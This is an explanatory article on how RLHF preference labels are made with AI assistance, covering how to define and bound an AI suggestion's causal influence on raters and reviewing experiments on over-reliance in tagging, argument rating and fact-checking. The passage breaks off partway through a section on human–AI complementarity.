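# Tracing the Origin of Human Preference Labels Made with AI Assistance

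## How preference labels are made and where AI enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers rely on it where no program can check whether an answer is good, for example whether a story is dull, an explanation muddled or a refusal needlessly stiff. The judgments are collected as preference labels. A preference label is a record that a rater judged one of two or more model answers better than another. Raters, whom many papers call annotators or labellers, may be paid or simply asked to give these judgments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

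Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, gives two reasons for collecting comparisons rather than just good answers: nobody can write human preferences down as a formula for a computer to optimise, and telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparing answers gets harder as they get longer and more technical, which is one reason AI is now used to judge them too.

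### One comparison, from prompt to stored row

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons, in enough detail that a reader can follow one comparison from start to finish.

Labeling starts with a prompt from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two different models, out of a pool of 17, each write an answer. A rater recruited by a data company then reads the guidelines, which run to several pages. The rater must flag and skip some prompts, such as requests for medical advice or questions that need knowledge of events after July 2024. For the rest, the rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness. After scoring both answers, the rater compares them on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much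 better), with no zero, and writes a justification of a sentence or two.

Three to five raters do this independently for every pair, and the developers merge their scores by rule. They drop the pair if any rater marked both answers as invalid. Otherwise they average the three scores that are closest together and round the result. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3. The closest three, −2, −2 and −1, average about −1.7, so the merged label is −2, meaning the first answer is better. The two raters who preferred the second answer have no effect on the result. If the closest three scores span more than two points, the developers drop the pair as too subjective or too carelessly rated. They keep pairs that average to zero in the public release but leave them out of the reward model's training data.

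Some projects add a review step before merging. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series, the data company Scale AI put every annotation through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks.

The final record usually has three fields: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Even when raters used a finer scale, developers commonly reduce the ratings to this binary form for training, as Lambert notes. "Chosen" means only that the answer was preferred to the other one, and both may be wrong.

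### From rows to a reward model

A reward model is a language model whose output is a single number, a score r for an answer to a given prompt, instead of text. Developers usually train it on the assumption that differences in score predict raters' choices, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. Training widens the gap if the row has A as the chosen answer and narrows it if the row has B. The size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.18 when the rater chose A and 0.82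 when the rater chose B. The push is therefore about four and a half times as strong when the rater chose B. Labels that contradict the model's predictions change the model most, whether or not they are correct.

The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters. Another model writes the answers, and reinforcement learning makes that model more likely to write high-scoring ones.

Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, uses the same rows without a separate reward model. It replaces r with a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the starting model. Training then increases this value for chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

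### The points at which AI can enter

In the first years of RLHF, people were the only source of reliable feedback. Language model output now feeds every stage of the process, according to Lambert in *Lecture 7*. The pipeline that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses AI at most of these stages. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources for the company Skywork AI and kept 26 million after a long sequence of human and automatic checks. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification.

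- AI can write the answers, and nearly always does. Over 99% of the Skywork pairs contain prompts or answers from a model. This tells the rater nothing about which answer to prefer.
- It can draft the guidelines or the rubric (a list of criteria for scoring). For each Skywork pair, language models wrote down the kind of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, which qualities a user would want, and a guideline for that particular comparison. In a sample of 500 pairs, people gave these guidelines an average mark of 4.03 out of 5.
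- It can choose which items people see. Liu and colleagues used the model-written descriptions to send objective, uncontroversial pairs to raters first. Other researchers have gone by difficulty, and Lambert cites work in which the best mix sent hard items to people and most of the others to AI.
- It can suggest the label, or fill it in for the rater to confirm. To save time, Liu and colleagues had language models mark individual answers as correct or incorrect in batches beforehand. The raters still read the answers "in general", but no longer had to question a model themselves.
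- It can criticise the answers. A model lists what look like errors in each one, and the rater reads the list before deciding.
- It can supply evidence. Raters for *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) see the user's query and the candidate answers next to some retrieved reference notes and an analysis of what the user wanted. The analysis comes from the policy model, that is, the model in training. The stated purpose is to ground judgments in accurate information and not in intuition, but if the analysis misreads the query, the rater starts from the same misreading.
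- It can check the finished label, and overturn it. In the last stage of the Skywork pipeline a reward model compares its own prediction with the label on each pair. Where they agree, the pair passes; where they disagree, language models decide. Liu and colleagues also tried taking pairs from the discard pile and swapping chosen and rejected. Adding these reversed pairs raised their best reward model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

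These uses of AI affect human judgments in different ways. A suggestion, critique or piece of evidence reaches the rater before the decision and may change it, though only experiments can establish by how much. An automatic check runs after the decision and can reverse the label without the rater's knowledge. Using AI to select which pairs people label doesn't change their individual judgments, but it does change which pairs those judgments cover. If people saw mainly uncontroversial pairs, the dataset contains little human judgment on contested ones.

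### Unassisted, assisted and AI labels

An unassisted label comes from a rater who saw no AI output about the judgment. HelpSteer3-Preference is meant to contain only unassisted labels. Raters could search the web to check facts, but Wang and colleagues prohibited tools built on language models, and the two companies that managed the raters took measures to enforce the ban.

An AI label is one that a model produces without a human judging that item. Training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) show a language model some instructions, a text and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2, then record the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers repeat the question with the order swapped and average the results.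 If answer A gets 70% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 60% for A.

In tests at Google, human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those of a baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% with AI labels and 64% with human labels. The model trained on AI labels did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its answers harmless against 76%. The labelling model was PaLM 2, which is now several generations old, so its weaknesses are poor evidence of how well current models label. Lambert reports that AI feedback became the default after some early debate, though leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but systematically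 biased. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the mix of human and AI labels used for the latest models.

The assisted label falls between these. It comes from a rater who was shown, or who consulted, an assistant's output. "Assistant" here means any AI system that supplied the suggestion, critique or evidence, including an ordinary chatbot in another browser tab. The Skywork raters worked this way. Their protocol let them use search engines and some of the strongest chatbots of the time, and for questions of code correctness it had them instruct a language model to run the code. It did not let them leave the whole decision to a model, and they remained responsible for the final choice. Liu and colleagues write that they "still consider this process 'human annotation.'"

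That use of the words is defensible because a person did decide, but the same words also fit the HelpSteer3 labels, which were made under the opposite rule. Wording can also make AI labels sound like human ones. Skywork's "human-guided" labels come from language models that had up to eight similar, human-verified comparisons in their prompt. They are AI labels because no person decided on the pair being labeled.

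### Why developers want raters to have help

Lambert estimates that a piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, while AI feedback costs less than a cent. This difference in price explains the appeal of AI labels better than the appeal of AI assistance, because an assisted label still needs a human rater. The stronger motive for assistance is that people working alone cannot reliably check many of the answers that models now write. In the programming part of HelpSteer3-Preference, the average conversation is about 3,300 characters long and the average answer about 2,100, so a rater comparing two answers must read about 7,500 characters, much of it code, before checking anything. The Skywork raters spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair.

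One remedy is to hire people who know the subject. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Skywork had fewer than 20 trained raters for all subjects, and Liu and colleagues found that non-experts could not judge which response was better in some pairs. They considered language models with tools the only practical alternative to paying for experts.

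They also measured how much this help improved a reward model. They took a model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and trained it on each of three sets of comparisons, which the same raters had judged under different conditions. The score rose by 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had the model-written descriptions and guidelines, and by 3.2 points under the full protocol, which added search engines and chatbots. The difference between 0.4 and 1.1 is hard to distinguish from noise, because the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone re-judged them. The increase to 3.2 is too large to explain that way, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the search engines.

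A second comparison looks just as favourable but is weaker evidence. On objective questions, labels from people without language models matched Skywork's verified labels 81% of the time, compared with 93% for labels from language models given human guidance and similar verified examples. But the verified labels were made by raters who could use chatbots. Some of the agreement may arise because language models influenced both sets of labels, and the figures don't show how much.

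### What the stored row leaves out

Liu and colleagues write each preference pair as a triple of the conversation, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Suppose a user asks why a short program crashes, and answer A is labelled as chosen. A software engineer may have run the code and seen that A was right. A rater who does not program may have accepted a model's verdict that B was incorrect. A language model may have chosen A by putting 60% probability on "1", without human review. Or a rater may have picked B, and a filter then swapped the two answers. The triple is the same in all four cases, and so is the term it adds to the Bradley–Terry calculation. Training runs equally well in each case, so it gives developers no reason to record how the label was made.

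## What it means for a label to have an origin

A rater compares two answers to the earlier question about the crashing program. The rater sees a note from the assistant recommending answer A, reads both answers and clicks A. Asking where this label came from could mean who entered it, what AI output the rater saw, whether that output changed the choice, or who is responsible for the result.

Entry is the simplest of these, but the rater's click is often not the last step. In the HelpSteer3 and Skywork pipelines, a program could later discard or reverse the rater's choice. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They found that decisions at every stage, from designing the task to settling disagreements, shape the labels, and they note that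 teams seldom write these decisions down.

Exposure means that a rater saw AI output before or while deciding. What the interface displayed is a good but imperfect guide to exposure, since a rater can leave a panel unread. Influence means that the rater would have given a different label without that exposure. Responsibility means having to defend the label when someone challenges it and correct it if it is wrong. A project assigns responsibility through its rules, as Skywork did, rather than by measurement.

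### Four hard cases

Suppose first that the rater would have chosen A anyway. Then the rater saw the assistant's suggestion, but it didn't influence the label. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) leaves such people out of its measure of persuasion, because convincing them would be "preaching to the converted". The rate at which people follow suggestions therefore overstates influence, possibly by a lot. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in the courts, cites one trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time, and a separate laboratory study in which advice changed participants' predictions in 7% of cases. The two figures can't be compared directly because the people and tasks differed, but people can follow advice often even if it rarely changes their minds.

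Now suppose the rater reads the note, disagrees and clicks B. This doesn't prove that the note had no influence. The rater would often have picked B without it, but the note may have defended A so badly that it drew attention to a flaw the rater would otherwise have missed. Counts of rejected suggestions have the same limitation. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators overruled 101 of a model's suggestions that a tweet was supportive. The count is good evidence that the students were checking the suggestions, but it can't establish what they would have chosen without them.

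A third rater leans towards B until the assistant points to a line in the programming language's documentation. The rater looks it up, sees that A is right and switches. That is influence in the full sense, and also an improvement. Over-reliance is much narrower: it means following the assistant where it is wrong and the rater alone would have done better. An audit that treated all influence as damage would count the assistant's most useful work against it. (Whether a label that changed in this way is still a human judgment is a separate question.)

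In the last and most awkward case, a rater has worked through a hundred items with suggestions and noticed that the assistant tends to suggest answers with worked examples. On the next item no suggestion appears, and the rater picks the answer with the worked example. This label is unassisted by definition, but the earlier suggestions shaped it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) allows for this by distinguishing the decision a person makes when an algorithm gives no recommendation on a case from the decision the same person would make if there were no algorithm.

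### Influence as a counterfactual

Statisticians define influence precisely using potential outcomes. Each pair of item and rater has two possible labels. Y(1) is the label the rater gives the item with assistance, and Y(0) is the label the same rater gives it without assistance. Assistance influenced the label if Y(1) and Y(0) differ. The rater can label the item with or without assistance, but not both, so only one of the two labels ever exists.

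The definition needs to specify what "without" means. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a lawsuit over whether a cholesterol drug had given patients diabetes. One patient took 80 mg a day for three years. Whether the drug caused her illness may depend on whether that dose is compared with nothing or with 40 mg. The same problem arises with labels. The rater who switched after seeing the documentation might have found the same page with a search engine. In that case, the chatbot made a difference compared with no help, but not compared with ordinary search. The definition also needs to specify the outcome, because a suggestion that moves a score from −1 to −2 changes the score but not the binary label.

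McLaughlin and Spiess bring out another choice of comparison. A rater could face the same choice with the assistant recommending A, recommending B, or giving no recommendation. A rater who would pick the same answer each time ignores the assistant, one who would pick whatever it recommends complies, and one who would always pick the opposite defies it. The remaining type picks one answer when there is no recommendation and the other whenever there is one, whichever answer is recommended. A rater who chose A when the assistant recommended it, and would have chosen A anyway, may be ignoring the assistant or may be a complier who happened to agree with it. In both cases the label is the same as it would have been with no recommendation, but only the rater who ignores the assistant would still have chosen A if it had recommended B.

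### Why a perfect log cannot prove influence

A log of every word on the screen, every eye movement, and every click with its time would show that the note appeared, that the rater looked at it for four seconds, and that the rater then clicked A. It would still not contain Y(0), the label the rater would have given without the note.

Dawid and Musio distinguish questions about the effects of causes from questions about the causes of effects. An example of the first is what tends to happen if people take a certain drug. An example of the second is whether the drug caused a particular patient's diabetes. In the second example, we already know that she took the drug and has diabetes, and we are uncertain only about how the two are related. Experiments on other people answer the first kind of question well, but the second only within limits.

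Even detailed knowledge of the steps between a cause and an effect can leave it uncertain whether one produced the other. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) gives an example in which a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, and Ann, who took it, is healthy. The probability that she owes her health to the medicine is between 50% and 100%. If researchers could also observe an unlimited chain of intermediate steps, all behaving alike and all turning out as they should if the medicine was working, the range would shrink only to between 58% and 100%. Chains with a special structure can raise the lower limit further, at best to two thirds.

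Evidence against influence can be far stronger than evidence for it, since one missing link may be enough to rule the cause out. If the log shows that the rater submitted A before the note had loaded, that note did not influence that label. So a log can sometimes rule out a particular suggestion's influence on an individual label, but it can't prove that influence.

One could try to get round this by asking for the rater's own answer first, then showing the suggestion and allowing a revision. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance in a way that requires the person's own prediction from before they see the AI's. This procedure comes as close as anyone can to seeing both labels, and a revision from B to A straight after a suggestion of A is strong evidence that the suggestion caused the change. It isn't quite proof, because people sometimes change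 their minds on a second look without any help. The procedure also alters what it measures. Someone who has already committed to B may resist a suggestion they would have followed had they seen it first, so the revisions may not reflect the suggestion's influence in a project where raters see it from the start.

### How many labels did the suggestions switch?

For a large group of labels the unseen half can be partly recovered. Suppose a project assigns comparisons at random, some to raters who see the assistant's suggestion and some to raters who have never worked with it. The developers record the suggestion for every item but hide it from the second set of raters. Unassisted raters pick the suggested answer 60% of the time, and assisted raters pick it 80% of the time. Because chance alone decided who got help, the assisted raters would also have picked it about 60% of the time if they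 had worked alone. (The example ignores sampling error.)

Every 100 assisted labels then divide into four kinds, whose sizes nobody can observe directly:

| | Matches the suggestion with assistance | Does not match it with assistance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would match it without assistance | a (agreed anyway) | r (reacted against it) | 60 |
| Would not match it without assistance | s (switched to it) | n (held out) | 40 |
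| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

We want to find s. The first row gives a + r = 60, and the first column gives a + s = 80. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives s = 20 + r. Since r can't be negative, s is at least 20. The second row gives s + n = 40, and n can't be negative either, so s is at most 40. The suggestions therefore switched at least 20% and at most 40% of all the labels.

Both ends of the range are possible. At the low end, 60 labels would have matched anyway, 20 switched to the suggestion, 20 held out and none reacted against it. At the high end, 40 would have matched anyway, 40 switched to the suggestion and 20 switched away from it. These are very different groups of raters, and both produce exactly 60% and 80%. In general, if p0 and p1 are the unassisted and assisted rates of matching, the share switched to the suggestion satisfies

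max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ s ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that no tighter limits follow from such an experiment without further assumptions.

The switched share depends on which labels are counted. Of the 100 labels, 80 match the suggestion, and among those the switched share lies between 20/80 and 40/80, or 25% and 50%. This range bounds the probability that the assistant was the reason for any given match. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity, and mention that courts have often held an exposure responsible for a harm if it more than doubled the rate of that harm, because the probability must then exceed one half. The rise here, from 60% to 80%, is well below a doubling.

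Jun and Lee's persuasion rate is instead a share of the people who could have been persuaded, here the 40 who would otherwise have chosen the other answer, and it is at least 50%. The suggestions also influenced the labels that moved away from them, so the total share of changed labels is s + r, which can be anything from 20% to 60%. Reactions against the suggestion may account for anywhere from none to all of the 20 labels that differ from it.

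#### If nobody reacts against suggestions

If r is zero, each range narrows to a single value. Exactly 20% of all labels switched, which is 25% of those that match, and the persuasion rate is exactly 50%. Analysts often assume that r is zero, an assumption called monotonicity or "no defiers". McLaughlin and Spiess defend it as reasonable for most recommendations, since going against a recommendation usually makes sense only if the algorithm is badly designed or the person has perverse incentives.

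The assumption that a suggestion never turns a rater against the suggested answer seems fair when the assistant says only "A is better." It is less safe when the assistant also gives reasons, because a rater may find a reason false and reject an answer they would otherwise have accepted. Experiments can refute the assumption, for instance if assisted raters match the suggestion less often than unassisted raters on some kind of item, but they can't confirm it in general, because that would require seeing the label a rater would give each item both with and without assistance.

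Equal rates do not rule out influence either. If both sets of raters matched the suggestion 60% of the time, up to 40% of labels could still have switched towards it while another 40% switched away. Similarly, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that a judge misclassified cases at the same rate with and without algorithmic recommendations, but this does not show how many individual decisions the recommendations changed.

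#### Splitting the labels into kinds

Information about the comparisons can narrow the range. Suppose half are easy and half are hard. On easy ones, raters match the suggestion 95% of the time with or without help. On hard ones, they match it 25% of the time without help and 65% with help. The averages are still 60% and 80%. Applying the formula to each half gives a switched share of 0% to 5% for easy comparisons and 40% to 65% for hard ones. The overall range is then 20% to 35% instead of 20% to 40%.

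The gain is much larger for anyone interested in a particular label. If a label matches the suggestion on a hard item, the probability that the assistant was the reason is now between 62% and 100%. On an easy item, it is about 5% at most. Before the split, the range was 25% to 50% for both labels. The labels themselves haven't changed, but the "probability that this label was influenced" is a share within some group of similar labels, so it changes when the analyst picks a better group.

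In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers tag 200 quotations from community conversations about Covid-19, with a majority of five deciding each tag. Crowds without assistance applied the tag "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while crowds who saw suggestions from GPT-4 applied it to 19. If the two sets of workers were otherwise alike, at most about 4 of those 19 tags would have been there without the suggestions, so the suggestions account for at least about 15. The counts are small, so this figure is rough, but the suggestions almost certainly increased use of the tag. We still can't tell which 15 tags they account for. Checking which 4 quotations the unassisted crowds tagged doesn't settle it, because those crowds were different people.

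### What each kind of evidence can answer

Good records can show who or what entered a single label, what AI output the interface displayed, and who is responsible for the label under the project's rules. They can occasionally rule out that the AI output influenced the label. They can establish that it did only in the extreme case where unassisted raters never choose the suggested answer on items of that kind, and even then the evidence comes from those raters' choices, not from the label's own log.

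For a group of labels, logs alone can show how often raters followed suggestions and whether they followed them more readily over time. Measuring how many of the labels the suggestions changed requires a comparison with labels made without assistance on randomly chosen items. If raters choose for themselves when to consult a chatbot, they will probably do so on the items they find hard, and the comparison will mix the effect of the chatbot with the effect of difficulty.

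Records of voluntary use are still useful because they can add to what an experiment shows. Tian and Pearl give an invented example. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people given a drug die, against 14 of 1,000 who go without. Taken alone, these figures show only that the drug caused at least 12.5% of the deaths among those who took it. Outside the trial, where people choose for themselves and half take the drug, 2 of 1,000 takers and 28 of 1,000 non-takers die. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it, and the non-takers already account for all 28. So none of the takers would have died without the drug, and it caused both of their deaths. The numbers are contrived to give a clean answer, but the same reasoning applies to a project that has both a randomised comparison and a record of when raters chose to use a chatbot.

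The unit of randomisation also matters. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment that randomised, case by case, whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. That design is simple and uses every case, but it assumes that recommendations on earlier cases do not affect later ones. This assumption may not hold for a rater who has learned the assistant's habits. Suppose raters who have never had assistance match the assistant's suggestion 60% of the time, while raters used to assistance match it 80% of the time when they see it and 68% when they don't. An experiment that randomised item by item would find a difference of 12 points, although the difference between a project with the assistant and one without it is 20 points.

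Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, prove that this design is biased whenever outcomes steadily rise or fall with accumulated exposure. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use. In the judge's case, the researchers tested for carry-over and found none, though the test may have been too weak to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead, so that some always get assistance, some never do, some start partway through and others lose it partway through. Comparing those who have just lost it with those who never had it isolates what raters carry over into items with no suggestion. The estimates are less precise, because each comparison uses only some of the raters and one rater's labels tend to resemble one another.

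## How far AI suggestions change human ratings

In 2022, in one of the first attempts to give raters an AI critic, researchers at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques noticed more flaws. In 2024 OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that looks for errors in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

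Newer experiments measure how AI assistance changes ratings. In each, the researchers designed the assistance and knew which raters saw it. They couldn't have known this if raters had consulted a chatbot without telling them.

### Suggested tags

The largest shift comes from the Covid-19 tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, in which suggestions raised the number of quotations given one tag from 4 to 19. Each rater saw about 20 quotations and could give each any of 20 tags, such as "Getting back to normal" or "Mistrust or skepticism". One group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of GPT-4's tags under the quotation, headed "Suggested tags:". A third saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI:". A fourth saw GPT-4's tags already highlighted among the answer options. Five raters tagged every quotation in each group.

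The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's tags the raters had also applied:

| Raters who applied the tag | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Highlighting the suggestions in advance produced the 38% in the bottom row. Telling raters that the tags came from an AI made little difference. Those raters' results fell within the same narrow ranges, and they found the suggestions about as helpful as the other raters did.

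If the groups were otherwise alike, Tian and Pearl's limits apply to these figures. The rise from 40% to 81% then means that the suggestions changed the majority's decision on between 41% and 60% of GPT-4's tags. Even 41% is a very large share for a procedure that many projects would call human review.

The suggestions did not save time. Raters averaged 54 seconds per quotation without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, though the assisted groups also had to answer a question about how good the suggestions were. Assisted raters felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unassisted raters.

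The shift also raised GPT-4's measured performance. Developers often measure a model's tagging with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and superfluous tags. The same GPT-4 tags scored .47 when the unassisted majority was treated as the correct answer and .79 when the assisted majority was. Llama 3.1's score rose from .44 to .79 when the correct answers came from annotators who had seen its suggestions. The effect varied a lot between tags. GPT-4's score for "Health Education & Support" rose from .20 to .76, while its score for "Discussion of post-pandemic future" stayed at .81.

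None of this shows that the assisted tags were worse. A rater who has to keep 20 tags in mind will overlook some that fit. A suggestion can remind the rater of those, but it can also lead the rater to choose a tag that doesn't fit. Telling these effects apart would require an independent set of correct tags, which the experiment didn't have.

Agreement between raters can't settle the matter either, because they all saw the same suggestions. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then right about 84% of the time. If all five simply follow one assistant that is right 70% of the time, they agree perfectly and the majority is right only 70% of the time. (Such shared errors also affect any model trained on the labels.)

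Schroeder and colleagues report 410 raters in the preprint and 350 in the conference version. The figures above are from the preprint. In both versions, raters tagged themes, which differs from choosing the better of two answers in ways that matter for the size of the effect.

### Arguments that add no facts

AI assistants can give arguments as well as suggest tags. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's arguments change people's ratings of answers to common-sense questions. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the answer to rate is "bedroom". GPT-4o's arguments add no facts about this person. The argument for "bedroom" is that bedrooms are quiet and private, and the argument against it is that people in many households share them.

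Raters scored how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The 100 questions came from two benchmarks, and each had one correct and one incorrect answer. Five people rated each answer under each condition. Arguments against correct answers had the biggest effect, lowering the average score from about 4.1 to 2.7 on one benchmark and from about 4.4 to 3.3 on the other. Arguments for incorrect answers raised those answers' average score by almost half a point.

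Arguments for *correct* answers lowered those answers' scores by 0.26 points on one benchmark and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that people take an argument for something obvious as a hint that it may not be obvious. The result indicates that a suggestion can turn a rater against the suggested answer. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters.

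Showing raters both arguments together still skewed their ratings. Ratings of correct answers fell by about 0.7 points while ratings of incorrect answers barely changed, so the gap between them shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on the first benchmark and from about 1.9 to 1.5 on the second. This matters for preference labels because they depend on the gap between two answers. However, these raters scored answers one at a time, and someone who sees both answers side by side may be harder to sway.

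### Fact-checking with and without the AI's verdict

Common-sense questions have no firm right answers, so they can't show whether assistance makes raters better or worse. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users. Specially trained raters had already determined which sentences were accurate.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the majority verdict. They used the share of remaining outputs that agreed with the majority as the assistant's confidence.

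#### Sending people the items the AI is unsure about

The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers without assistance and 80.6% for their majority vote. Combining AI and human judgments still helped, because the AI's mistakes were concentrated where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority.

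Confidence-based routing uses this difference by letting the AI decide the items it is confident about and giving people the rest. The 280 sentences given to people make up 14.6% of the set, so routing adds 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, and brings the total to 89.3%. In a later run, raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations reached 84.5% by majority vote on the same sentences. They scored 24 points higher than the AI, so routing the sentences to them adds about 3.5 points over the AI alone, for a reported total of 91.3%.

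Both totals are somewhat optimistic because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold that worked best on these same sentences. A threshold chosen in advance would probably do a little worse. Practice is a bigger problem for the comparison between the two totals.

#### What the raters saw

Jain and colleagues also compared ten groups of crowdworkers, with about 72 people in each. One group worked alone and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The results on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the groups were:

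| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other published figures. If raters averaged 69.8% overall and 86% on the roughly 60% of sentences where the AI was right, they must have averaged about 45% on the rest.

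The middle column of accuracy figures measures over-reliance directly, as the drop in accuracy compared with unassisted raters on items where the assistant is wrong. Showing raters the assistant's reasoning with its verdicts lowered their accuracy on these items by about 16 points, while showing them only the evidence did not lower it. The raters who saw the verdicts also gained the most where the assistant was right. Averaged over all items, these gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so their overall accuracy was not reliably different from that of unassisted raters.

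Jain and colleagues measure under-reliance by how often raters are still wrong when the assistant is right. By that measure every group under-relied, since none reached 100% accuracy in those cases.

The evidence helped without misleading because raters who saw only the quotations had to draw their own conclusions. The AI's conclusions on these sentences were wrong about 40% of the time, but its quotations came word for word from web pages and could still be useful. This also exposes a weakness in the measure, because Jain and colleagues sorted items by whether the AI's final verdict was right. Raters who saw only evidence may have seen good evidence even on items where the AI was counted as wrong.

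Like any comparison between groups, the measure also records only net effects, so raters whom the assistant rescued can hide others whom it misled.

Results from the other groups help to identify the cause. Search results without selected quotations made no difference. Where the AI's verdict was wrong, showing it alone lowered accuracy, but the drop was statistically significant only when a confidence score was added. Another group saw one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance but didn't help where the AI was right. Those raters had twice as much text to read as any other group, so they may have ignored it.

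Neither warnings nor extra pay stopped raters from over-relying on the AI. Raters saw several warnings in the interface that the AI's output could be misleading, and they learned in the tutorial that it made mistakes. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues promised raters double pay for the session if they got at least 80% right. Unassisted raters then did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them as before. Every form of assistance also slowed raters down.

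#### What happened as raters gained practice

Jain and colleagues later reopened the experiment to the same pool of people, who had by then done months of similar tasks. Unassisted raters were now right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% of the time on the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including reasoning, verdicts and confidence, were right on only 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, significantly less often than unassisted raters.

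This casts doubt on the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the first figure relies on unassisted raters who were mostly new to the task, while the second comes from a run open to everyone who had taken part before. In the final round, routing with unassisted raters reached 90.3% and routing with evidence reached 90.5%, practically the same. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the higher total. The ten-group comparison better supports showing evidence, because its groups worked at the same time and had similar experience.

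Practice may not fully explain the improvement, because the people who came back may have been better raters to begin with. Either way, it matters to anyone reading old labels that the same assistant, showing the same material, helped one set of raters and harmed or did nothing for another set from the same pool.

### When people have less to add

Routing helps only if people are better than the AI where the AI is unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found much less room for improvement on a broader set of problems. They compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 crowdworkers on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception detection.

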